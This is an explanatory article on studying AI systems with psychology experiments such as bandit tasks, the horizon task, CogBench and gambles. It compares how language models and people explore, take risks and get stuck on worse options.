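# Psychological experiments on AI systems: exploration, risky choice and judging one's own uncertainty

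## How psychological experiments are run on AI systems

Researchers can use methods from psychology to study how an AI system makes decisions. They give the system a task that psychologists designed for people or animals, such as playing slot machines with unknown payouts, choosing between gambles or rating its confidence in an answer. Then they compare its choices with those of people or of an ideal decision-maker. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) calls this field "machine psychology".

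An ordinary benchmark counts how many problems a system solves, whereas psychologists design tasks in which different ways of deciding produce different patterns of choices. An experimenter can then learn something about how the system decides from its choices alone.

### How each kind of system takes a task

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable word, so a repeated question gets the same answer. At temperature 1, it draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so asking the same question repeatedly gives a spread of answers, a little like the spread across a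 group of people.

The whole experiment has to fit into the prompt, the text that the model continues. In a slot-machine task from *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), the model is given a description of a casino with two machines and a list of what each has paid so far, and is asked which one to play next. The prompt ends with the word "Machine", so the model's next word is its choice. If the task continues, a program draws a payout, adds the choice and the payout to the list and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change, so anything it learns during the task comes from this list.

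A reinforcement-learning agent observes, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. Most such agents cannot read instructions, so the experimenter has to build a simulated laboratory where they can learn the task through rewards. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) describes one built inside a 3D video game. The agent stands in front of a virtual monitor and answers by turning its gaze to an item on the screen. It earns a reward of 1 for each correct trial and nothing otherwise, and has to work out the task from these rewards alone. Leibo and colleagues note that this is closer to experiments on monkeys than to experiments on people. Months of training may produce slow, habit-like learning that has no time to develop in a person who hears the rules and finishes within the hour.

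Two groups showed how slow training of this sort can produce a fast learner. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.) They trained a network with a memory on 20,000 such tasks, each with two new machines and 100 plays, and at every step fed it its own last action and the resulting reward. Then they froze the weights and gave it 300 new tasks. The agent still worked out which machine was better, using only its memory, but without the reward signal it performed at chance. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same division of labour, in which slow training stores a learning algorithm in the weights and the network's changing activity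 keeps track of the current task.

This is meta-training. Like a language model reading its list of payouts, a meta-trained agent learns while its weights stay fixed. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) proposes using such agents as models of human learning, because they can carry out Bayesian inference, which means updating beliefs by the rules of probability.

The usual measure of success in a bandit task is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option. Over T plays it is

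R = Σ (μ* − μₐ), summed over plays 1 to T,

where μ* is the average payoff of the best machine and μₐ that of the machine chosen on a given play. If the machines pay 0.8 and 0.2 on average, each play on the worse one adds 0.6. Because the formula uses average payoffs, a lucky win on a bad machine does not reduce regret.

### Why a score is not enough

Two players can have the same regret but decide in different ways. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a running example of two machines, one that pays out on 80% of plays and one that pays out on 20%. Suppose player A stays with a machine after a payout and switches after a miss, while player B ignores the results and picks the better machine 80% of the time out of habit.

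From the second play on, A also picks the better machine 80% of the time, because it stays on that machine whenever it pays (80% of the time) and leaves the worse one whenever it doesn't (also 80%). So both A and B win on 68% of plays and have a regret of about 12 over 100 plays. Their sequences of choices also look statistically alike. The experimenter can tell them apart only by comparing each choice with the result before it. A repeats every rewarded choice and no unrewarded one, while B has an 80% chance of picking the better machine whatever the last result was. This difference matters if the machines swap payouts, because A soon returns to winning 68% of the time while B drops to 32%.

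A's pattern is a behavioural signature, meaning a pattern of choices that only one of the competing decision processes should produce in a well-designed task. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) state the general point formally in *Position*. Let M be the score and φ the property of interest, such as the strategy. If two agents can have the same M but different φ, then M does not identify φ, and the experimenter needs a further measure, taken from the agents' actions, that differs when φ does.

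In Psychlab's visual search task, the player looks for a target among other items. When colour alone or orientation alone marks the target, people find it equally fast however many items there are. When only a combination of features marks it, their search time grows steadily with the number of items. UNREAL, the agent that Leibo and colleagues tested, and their human player were both nearly perfect at the task, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. But UNREAL took the same time whatever the number of items, even for combinations. The human data came from a single practised observer who was also an author of the paper. That would be weak evidence for a new effect, but it is less of a worry here because the human pattern is a textbook result.

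Where a signature is hard to see by eye, researchers fit a cognitive model, an equation with a few interpretable parameters that describes how the choices were made. A common one for bandit tasks gives each machine a value V and updates it after every play:

new V = old V + α × (reward − old V).

The parameter α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a payout of 1 from a machine valued at 0.5 raises its value to 0.55. A second parameter sets how strictly the choices follow the values. It is usually called the "inverse temperature" and is estimated from the choices, whereas the experimenter sets the sampling temperature. Fitting means searching for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. Wilson and Collins advise first testing whether the procedure recovers known parameters from simulated choices, and always including serious rival models.

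An experimenter can therefore judge a system's behaviour against three standards. The first is an optimal strategy, although the exact optimum is too hard to compute for most bandit tasks. For the simple two-machine task, the optimum is a method called the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues' meta-trained agent had more regret than this method but less than two standard algorithms, at least when averaged over the best five of 100 training set-ups. The second standard is human data, which vary a good deal in quality. Psychlab, for example, had only one human observer. The third is a set of fitted parameters, which are only as meaningful as the model behind them.

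### Famous puzzles and fresh tasks

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) was the first widely known study of this kind on a large language model. It tested the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 at temperature 0, starting with 12 vignettes, which are short, fixed descriptions of a hypothetical situation. Most of them were famous in psychology. On one, the Linda problem, GPT-3 made the same mistake that people tend to make. It judged that an outspoken, politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

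GPT-3 answered six of the 12 problems correctly. Binz and Schulz classed all 12 answers as human-like, but by a loose standard that counted both correct answers and common human errors. In Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the player must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, since only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people pick A and 4. GPT-3 picked A and 7, and Binz and Schulz still classed its answer as human-like because it was correct.

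When they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. The order doesn't affect the logic, so GPT-3's first answer did not come from a general grasp of the rule. The printed prompt also describes the cards as having a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, although the rule is about vowels. Both versions contain this mistake, so it cannot explain the change of answer, but giving the textbook solution to a garbled puzzle looks more like recall than reasoning. Other small changes also led GPT-3 to wrong answers. Told that 85% of a city's cabs were green and 15% blue, it put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20%, although those percentages leave no black cabs.

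Newer models do much better on a reworded version of the card test. In August 2025, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) ran a version that replaced the cards with airline passengers and the rule with one about passports. Their paper, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, reports that in English Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 58 of 58 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 54 and GPT-4o in 49, compared with 11 of 58 people. The models, but not the people, were also told to ignore any well-known puzzles. The researchers did not vary the order of the passengers, so it is unknown whether these models would pass the check that GPT-3 failed. Wording still mattered somewhat, as GPT-4o was right in only 24 of 53 runs in Russian.

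Instead of a vignette, researchers can use a program to generate a task with new numbers on each trial and feedback on the model's own choices. The answers cannot have been published in advance, and hundreds of trials allow analyses that are impossible with a single answer. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 generated gambles and a slot-machine task, in which it had lower regret than people but showed no sign of seeking out the less familiar machine. Wording is still a problem in generated tasks, and Binz and Schulz acknowledge that a different text template might have changed their results.

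### CogBench

In February 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues combined seven experiments into a standard set of tests called CogBench and ran it on 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. CogBench generated new versions of six of the tasks, while the seventh used fixed questions about delayed payments. CogBench produces scores and ten behavioural measures.

| Task | What the player does | What the choices measure |
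|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Judges which of two urns a ball came from | Weight given to prior odds; weight given to new evidence |
| Horizon task | Plays two slot machines once or six times, after seeing four payouts | Directed exploration (choosing an option because little is known about it); random exploration (variability that does not target the uncertain option) |
| Restless bandit | Plays two machines that swap payouts from time to time, and rates confidence | How well confidence matches accuracy |
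| Instrumental learning | Plays four pairs of machines in mixed order | Learning rate; optimism bias (learning more from good surprises than from bad ones) |
| Two-step task | Picks a spaceship, then an alien to trade with | Use of a learned map of which choice leads where |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between sooner and later payments | Preference for immediate gains |
| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon for money, which is lost if it bursts | Risk-taking |

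Coda-Forno and colleagues scaled every measure so that 0 stands for random choice and 1 for the average person. None of the seven best-known models was human-like on most of the behavioural measures. The balloon task also showed, as with the two slot-machine players, that different behaviour can produce the same score. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version scored the same but were at opposite extremes of risk-taking.

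The finding that drew the most attention was that models behaved more like people after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. On a two-dimensional map of the ten measures, models with this training were about twice as close to human behaviour as those without it, but such maps are for visualisation and distort distances. In the measures themselves, their average distance to people was 11.7% smaller. That figure compares plain group averages, and the groups also differed in other ways, including model size. For models from 2023, the results seem to support a modest effect in the reported direction.

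### Reasoning and conversational models

All of these models answered more or less immediately unless prompted to work in steps. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out extended working before they answer, while conversational models answer without it. This difference matters a great deal in experiments on choice.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between pairs of gambles, in many versions, and asked each model ten times per version at temperature 1. They compared the models' choices with the human choices and with those of a simulated player who always takes the higher expected payoff. They also fitted a mathematical model to the choices, with parameters such as attitude to risk.

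The leading models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much like one another and like the payoff maximiser, with correlations to it of 0.86 to 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations to the maximiser below 0.5. Neither group closely resembled people, and the best match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices. People correlated with the maximiser at only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which human choices are known to differ from the maximiser's. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact figures might change with a wider set.

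Comparing variants of the same open model gave a hint about the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical variant behaved like a reasoning model, and two other model families showed the same split. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. This training brought models closer to the maximiser and usually took them slightly further from people, whereas CogBench had linked training on human feedback with more human-like choices. Results from GPT-3 or GPT-4.1 are therefore a poor guide to how a reasoning model will choose, even one from the same company.

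## Directed and random exploration in short choice tasks

A player who always picks whichever of two slot machines has paid more so far may never find out that the other one pays more on average. The other machine may pay less on the turn when the player tries it, but the player can use the result in every later choice. Psychologists call this the explore-exploit dilemma, where exploiting means choosing whatever currently looks best.

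People deal with it by combining the two kinds of exploration that CogBench measures. In directed exploration, they pick the unfamiliar option on purpose, while in random exploration, their choices become more variable. Random exploration doesn't require the player to keep track of what is uncertain. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026), it can come close to optimal performance if done correctly.

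### A choice rule with an uncertainty bonus

One equation can describe both kinds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted a version of it to people and to language models. The probability of choosing option k is

P(k) = exp(β[Qₖ + φSₖ]) / Σ exp(β[Qᵢ + φSᵢ]), summed over all options i.

Q is the player's estimate of an option's average payoff and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. The weight φ sets how many bonus points an option gets for being uncertain, so it measures directed exploration. β is the inverse temperature, and a lower β means more random exploration. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax rule.

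Suppose a player values a little-known machine at 50 with an uncertainty of 10, and a familiar one at 52 with an uncertainty of 4. Let β be 0.2 and φ be 0.5. The little-known machine scores 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 and the familiar one scores 52 + 0.5 × 4 = 54. With two options, only the difference in scores matters, so the player chooses the little-known machine with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2 × 1)), or 55%. Without the uncertainty bonus, the little-known machine would be 2 points behind and the player would choose it 40% of the time.

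Extra noise moves choices towards an even split, whereas a bonus always moves them towards the little-known machine. If β falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and there is no bonus, the little-known machine's share rises from 40% to 48%, but no amount of noise can take it past 50%. If the machines' values are swapped, so that the little-known machine is the one worth 52, the same increase in noise lowers its share from 60% to 52%, while the bonus raises it from 60% to 73%.

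A player's tendency to repeat the last choice can hide a bonus for uncertain options. Zhang and colleagues' fullest version of the rule adds a third term, ρ, to the score of whichever option the player chose last. If the player in the example has just played the familiar machine and ρ is 3 points, that machine's score rises to 57 and the little-known machine's share drops back to 40%. An experimenter who left ρ out of the rule would conclude that this player had no interest in uncertain options.

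A language model's sampling temperature is easy to confuse with random exploration. If a model gives machine F a probability of 90% and machine J 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases J's share of the choices from 10% to 25%, however many choices remain. But human random exploration increases when there is more to gain from learning, so someone whose choices are just as erratic on the last play of a game as on the first is not exploring.

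### The horizon task

Directed and random exploration are hard to tell apart in an ordinary bandit task. Players choose the better machine more often, so eventually the machine they know least about is usually the one that looks worse. When they pick it, they could be looking for information or making a noisy choice. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the horizon task in 2014 to solve this problem. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) explain the logic in detail in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*.

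Each game has two new machines. Each machine's payouts vary around an average that is fixed for the game, with a standard deviation of 8 points in the version described in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*. The experimenter tells the player which machine to use for the first four plays. The player then gets either one free choice (horizon 1) or six (horizon 6). A player with one free choice can't use new information on a later play, so they should take the machine that looks better, while a player with six may earn more points overall by exploring first.

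The forced plays also control how much the player knows about each machine. In the unequal condition, the player sees one payout from one machine and three from the other. Choosing the machine seen once counts as information-seeking, and directed exploration is the increase in such choices from horizon 1 to horizon 6. In the equal condition, the player sees two payouts from each machine, so neither is more informative. Choosing the machine with the lower average then counts as a noisy choice, and random exploration is the increase in such choices from horizon 1 to horizon 6. Most analyses use only the first free choice, because after that choice players again see more payouts from the machine they like.

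The difference between horizons matters more than either figure alone, because some people generally dislike unfamiliar options or choose erratically, and these tendencies should show up in both kinds of game. Subtracting the horizon 1 result removes them. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug study that used the task, makes the same point.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 people and confirmed that both information-seeking and noise increase at the longer horizon. To test whether the extra noise might be a pattern too complicated for the usual equation to capture, they trained several kinds of neural network to predict the choices. The networks fitted the data better than the equation, but even when their input identified the player, they predicted only 76% of first free choices at horizon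 6, compared with 82% at horizon 1. This gap was present from each person's first game. The results are good evidence that much of the extra variability is real randomness, although the networks could not account for anything the experiments had not recorded.

There is also some evidence that the two kinds of exploration depend on different brain processes. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in an area at the front of the brain. Directed exploration fell (the fitted information bonus at horizon 6 dropped by about 4.8 points), but random exploration did not measurably change. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest effect on random exploration.

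### GPT-3 and CogBench on the horizon task

Binz and Schulz turned the horizon task into text and gave it to GPT-3 in 2022. The prompt stated how many rounds were left, and GPT-3 had to choose with its next word. Its average regret was 2.72 points, compared with 3.24 for people.

GPT-3 achieved this without either of the human horizon effects. In the unequal condition, having six choices left instead of one did not significantly change how often it picked the more informative machine (the estimated effect was −0.15, with an uncertainty of 0.27). It strongly favoured the machine it had seen three times. Binz and Schulz suspect that this comes partly from training on next-word prediction, since a name that has just appeared several times in a text is likely to appear again. Such a habit of repetition could hide an uncertainty bonus. A constant habit should cancel out when the two horizons are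 compared, but a very strong one makes a horizon effect hard to detect.

In the equal condition, GPT-3 usually chose the machine with the higher average, and did so more reliably when the gap was larger. Binz and Schulz describe this as "at least a rudimentary form of random exploration", because the choices did not follow the averages perfectly. That label seems generous, because GPT-3 ran at temperature 0, so its departures from the better average must have been fixed responses to particular prompts. Random exploration would also require these departures to be more common at horizon 6, and they were not.

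The way regret changed over a game suggests how GPT-3 beat people without exploring. In games with a single free choice, GPT-3 and people did equally well. In the longer games, GPT-3 had lower regret than people on the first free choice, as one would expect if people were giving up some reward to learn about the machines. People then improved faster and were level with GPT-3 or slightly ahead by the last choice, but six choices were too few to make up for their higher regret at the start. Low regret in this task is therefore weak evidence of good exploration, and in such a short game a player can even do better by not exploring.

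CogBench produced the same combination in early 2024. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured directed exploration by the effect of the horizon on choices in the unequal condition. They measured random exploration by how much the longer horizon weakened the effect of the payout difference in the equal condition. Of the seven best-known models, all except Google's PaLM 2 earned more than people, but they did so without human-like exploration, apart from LLaMA-2-70-chat, which had more random exploration than people.

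This shows that the result was not unique to GPT-3. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Coda-Forno and colleagues reused Binz and Schulz's prompting method. The models again ran at temperature 0 and had to name a machine immediately. Agreement between the studies therefore cannot show whether the result would hold with a different prompt.

### Changing the prompt

Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023) tested this in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*. They gave the horizon task to three OpenAI models available in June 2023: text-davinci-002 (the version of GPT-3 they say Binz and Schulz used), text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tried several prompts and temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

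One prompt asked the model to reason step by step before choosing. Another, called Quasi-CoT, had the model continue from the words "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", so it mentioned reasoning but made the model choose immediately. Step-by-step reasoning led to lower regret than the original prompt, and Quasi-CoT led to higher regret. Text-davinci-002 could not complete the reasoning version because it failed to state a choice at the end. With altered prompts, even text-davinci-002's regret fell over the six free choices, as it does in people. GPT-3.5 Turbo with the Quasi-CoT prompt came closest to the human curve.

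Loya and colleagues' conclusion that the difference from people "vanishes under simple variations of prompt" goes further than their measure allows. Falling regret shows that a player does better as the game goes on, but not why. Every play adds another payout to the record, so a player whose choices are equally random throughout, and who has no interest in uncertain options, will also tend to improve. A higher temperature can make the curve look more human just by making the first choices worse, which leaves more room for improvement. Loya and colleagues found higher initial regret and a steeper fall at higher temperatures, and they compared the prompts at whichever temperature gave each model the steepest fall.

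The reply does not report whether the models chose the less familiar machine more often at horizon 6 than at horizon 1. So Binz and Schulz's finding about directed exploration still holds for the prompt they used, and nobody had yet tested it with other prompts. The reply does undermine any general claim based on GPT-3's regret, since a few words in the prompt were enough to move a model from worse than people to better.

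Loya and colleagues also tested two other prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they gave the model the calculations it needed and told it to rely on the average payouts, it had lower regret than people. It did worse than random choice when they told it to pick the machine it had seen less often. A model can evidently choose unfamiliar options when instructed to, but directed exploration also requires working out when the information is worth accepting a lower expected payout.

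### What reasoning changes

By 2025, researchers could compare conversational models with reasoning models, and Zhang and colleagues did so on two tasks with existing human data. In the first, 45 people recruited online had played 20 games of ten rounds, each game with two machines whose average payoffs stayed fixed. In the second, 31 men, mostly university students, had played 300 rounds with four machines whose average payoffs drifted up and down. The men were taking part in a drug study, and Zhang and colleagues used only their results under placebo.

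The conversational models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues told them to answer without explanation in some runs and invited them to "think out loud" in others. The preprint lists o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reasoning models, but Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash as a fast conversational model, which makes the Gemini comparison somewhat less reliable. Each model played 300 games of the first task but only 15 of the second.

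The table gives the fitted uncertainty bonus φ and the total regret. The conversational models answered directly. The table also includes UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each machine's average reward and plays the machine with the highest sum.

| Player | Bonus, two fixed machines | Regret, two fixed machines | Bonus, four drifting machines | Regret, four drifting machines |
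|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.26 | 13.5 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| o3-mini | 2.56 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.56 | 10.7 | −5.42 | 3,248 |
| Gemini, listed as reasoning | 1.67 | 15.7 | −2.76 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 10.9 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 14.0 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 1.40 | 14.7 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

With two fixed machines, the conversational models had a slightly negative bonus, so they leaned towards the machine they knew better. This fits the results for GPT-3 and CogBench. All the reasoning models had a clearly positive bonus. Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning makes models more human-like. It did move the bonus in the human direction, but for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 the bonus was more than twice the human figure.

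Despite the extra exploration, every reasoning model had higher regret on this task than its conversational counterpart. The differences are small, roughly the regret from one bad choice or less, but like the horizon task results, they suggest that in a ten-round game a player can do well by exploiting early.

In the drifting task, by contrast, a machine that was poor 50 rounds ago may now be the best. Here reasoning cut regret by about half and brought DeepSeek-R1 and the Gemini model level with people. Asking the three conversational models to think out loud also reduced regret in all of them, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 3,089 to 1,678. Because this compares each model with itself, the improvement must come from the written working or something else about the changed instruction. A difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o mini is harder to attribute to reasoning because the two models differ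 in many other ways.

Yet the fitted bonus stayed negative for every language model on this task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models "fail to engage in effective directed exploration". The word "effective" matters because UCB, which seeks out uncertain machines by design, also had one of the most negative fitted bonuses. This is probably because UCB assumes fixed payoffs, so its uncertainty about a machine depends mainly on how often it has played it. The fitted equation assumes that payoffs drift, so a machine becomes more uncertain the longer a player leaves it alone. A player who explores sensibly for fixed payoffs will neglect such machines and so get a negative bonus, as if they disliked uncertainty.

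The models may have made the same mistake. Like UCB, they tended to settle on the best-looking machine by about round 50 and then had to adjust, while people's rate of exploitation stayed fairly steady. The printed prompt included the information that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time" but not that the averages would drift. A model with a negative bonus here may therefore have misjudged where the uncertainty was rather than ignored it.

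Even the human figure depends on the equation. People's bonus was 0.88 when the equation included a term for repeating the last choice. Without that term it was 0.16, with a margin of error of about the same size, so almost no directed exploration remained. People on this task often repeated their last choice, and without a term for habit, this looks like a preference for the familiar. The journal version of the study, since published by INFORMS, reaches the same overall conclusions. Models that can think first explore much like people when there are two fixed machines, but a gap remains with four drifting ones.

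### Two identical machines

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, returned to immediate answers and studied repetition directly. They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds, and limited each answer to a single token (a word or piece of a word). In one version, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. Each model played 200 games at each of four sampling settings.

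The planets were identical, so no choice was better than another. People in an earlier experiment had split their choices almost evenly. The models also came fairly close to an even split on average, but that average combined games that were nearly all X with games that were nearly all Y. At temperature 0, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its games, Gemini 2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. The models almost always started with X, the planet named first, and whether they stayed there seems to have depended on the early results. After a round with no gold, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

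Wang, Ward and Zhang explain this with the learning equation and a softmax rule without an uncertainty bonus. They found low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22, and an inverse temperature of 5, the maximum their fitting procedure allowed. On their account, the models learn slowly and almost always choose the option with the highest estimated value.

The numbers do not quite support this. With gold counted as 1 and nothing as 0, a planet that pays 25% of the time has a value of about 0.25. If the other planet is still valued at 0, a player with an inverse temperature of 5 would choose the first one only 78% of the time. Such a player would switch far more often than these models did. The equation had no term for repeating the last choice, so a tendency to repeat may have pushed the fitted inverse temperature to its limit. Wang, Ward and Zhang acknowledge that including such a term might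 change the results. Plain repetition would also fit GPT-3's preference for the machine it had seen most often.

In a second version, planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%. At temperature 0, the models chose X in at least 95% of rounds and collected close to the 75 rewards an ideal player could expect. This is weak evidence that they can find the better option, because they always tried the better planet first. Swapping the reward rates would have made the test much harder.

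Raising the temperature did not turn repetition into exploration. Behaviour hardly changed between 0 and 1, as we would expect if the models gave one answer nearly all the probability. At temperature 2, DeepSeek still chose the same planet again after about 85% of its losses when the planets were identical. Gemini 2.5 became much more variable in the second version, but it switched after 32% of its wins as well as 51% of its losses, and its total fell from 74 rewards to 50. The researchers attribute the drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, so most of the loss must have come from Gemini 2.5 leaving the better planet long after it had enough evidence to stay.

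Repeating the same choice lost players little reward in either version, because the planets either gave equal rewards or the one the player favoured was better. In a much longer task, if a few unlucky results led a player to abandon the better option, the same habit could keep it choosing the worse one for the rest of the task.

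## Failure to keep exploring over long interactions

The simplest player that can get stuck on a worse option is called greedy. It tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best average payoff so far.

### How a greedy player gets stuck

Suppose one machine pays 1 point on 60% of plays and another on 40%, and a player tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance that the better machine pays nothing on its first play and the worse one pays. In that case, the player never tries the better machine again, because its average stays at 0 while the worse machine's average drifts from 1 towards 0.4 and can't reach 0 after paying once.

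The total risk is higher than 16%. In 24% of games, neither machine pays on its first play, and the player then stays for good with whichever pays first. If the player breaks ties with a coin toss, that machine is the worse one 40% of the time, which raises the risk to about 26%, before counting any games in which both machines paid at first.

This is hard to notice in a short game. A stuck player loses 0.2 points per play on average, or 2 points over ten plays, and luck alone often changes a ten-play total by that much. Most greedy players also end up on the better machine. As in the horizon task, a player can even do better for a while by not exploring. Over 1,000 plays, though, a stuck player loses 200 points, far more than luck could explain. Trying each machine several times at the start makes getting stuck less likely but doesn't rule it out.

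### Two algorithms that keep checking

UCB (upper confidence bound) adds an uncertainty bonus of √(C/n) to each machine's average, where n is how many times the player has tried the machine and C controls the size of the bonus. In the unlucky case above, with C = 1, the better machine scores 0 + 1 = 1 and the worse one 1 + 1 = 2. But if the worse machine gives no reward on the next two tries, its score falls to 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, and the player goes back to the better one. In a common version, C grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a neglected machine's bonus keeps rising until the player tries it again.

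Thompson sampling uses chance instead. For each machine, it keeps a probability distribution over possible payout rates, which starts flat and narrows as results come in. On every turn, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. If the better machine has missed once and the worse one has paid out once, the better machine still has a one-in-six chance of being picked on the next turn, so it will probably be played again soon.

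With either algorithm, total regret on a task like this grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of plays, so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero. But a greedy player's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

### Five buttons and 32 prompts

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, March 2024) is the best-known test of whether language models keep exploring. It used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. In the main task, one of five buttons paid off 60% of the time and the other four paid off 40% of the time. Most games lasted 100 rounds.

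Combining five either-or choices produced 32 prompt designs. The options were either buttons or advertisements. The prompt either hinted at the need to balance exploring and exploiting or gave no hint. It either listed every past round or gave only a count and an average for each option. The model had to either name one option or give a probability for each, and it either answered at once or reasoned first.

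With only 10 or 20 games per set-up, total reward was too noisy to separate good players from bad ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two patterns that predict poor long-run results. In a "suffix failure", the player never chooses the best option again after some round. In a "uniform-like failure", the player keeps choosing all the options about equally often, without using what it has learned. They measured uniform-like failure by multiplying the least-chosen option's share of plays by the number of options, so that 1 means a perfectly even split.

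With the basic prompt, which had no hint, summary or reasoning, GPT-4 had suffix failures in over 60% of 20 games of 500 rounds each. In most of the others, it quickly found the best button and kept pressing it. An average over all the games would hide this split, as with the two identical planets.

Only three of the GPT-4 set-ups in the main experiment avoided suffix failures. Two of these asked for probabilities instead of a single choice, and they had uniform-like failures. The third worked, and it combined the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning at temperature 0. The best of several set-ups may have been lucky over ten games, so the researchers ran it again for 40 games of 200 rounds. It still earned about as much as Thompson sampling. When they replaced the summary with the full list of rounds, suffix failures came back.

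On an easier task with four buttons and a gap of 0.5, GPT-4 chose much like a greedy player and mostly did well. On the harder task it often departed from the greedy choice, but not in a way that helped. The researchers also examined single decisions by GPT-3.5 after 30 rounds. In some set-ups that failed over whole games, its individual choices were within the normal range for good algorithms, so testing one choice at a time can miss the problem.

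### Reading the record and acting on it

GPT-4 did better with a summary, which suggests that it had trouble working out which button was ahead. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this directly by separating exploiting from exploring. In the simplest exploiting test, they gave a model a finished record of results from five options and asked which option had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the record grew longer and the averages got closer, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes.

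Exploiting is still difficult when the best option depends on changing circumstances. In one such task, the model read what each action had earned in other rooms, then had to choose an action to suit the objects in a new room. GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method, even though the true relationship was not linear. The regression was right only about 70% of the time.

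If models explored badly only because of poor arithmetic, a newer model given a ready-made summary should explore well in a simple task. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Over 50 rounds, the model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each round, the prompt included each partner's record so far and a note that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored. Much the same aids had worked for GPT-4 on the five buttons.

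All three models tended to send nearly all their questions to one partner, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one. With a gap of only 0.1 between the partners, even a careful player would often favor the wrong one after 50 rounds. The models' mistake was to stop checking after the first few rounds. Choi and colleagues also varied the partners' accuracy, and the models' choices were harder to excuse when the gap was larger. Qwen2.5-7B often gave almost every question to a partner who was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one partner early.

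Another experiment with Qwen2.5-7B used partners who were right 60% and 40% of the time, the same odds as in the worked case above. In half of the runs, the model mostly chose the worse partner in the last ten rounds, which is more often than a greedy player would get stuck. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut this to 23% of runs, and it fell to zero when a program calculated the scores and the model only had to choose. So this model could use exploration scores but could not reliably calculate them.

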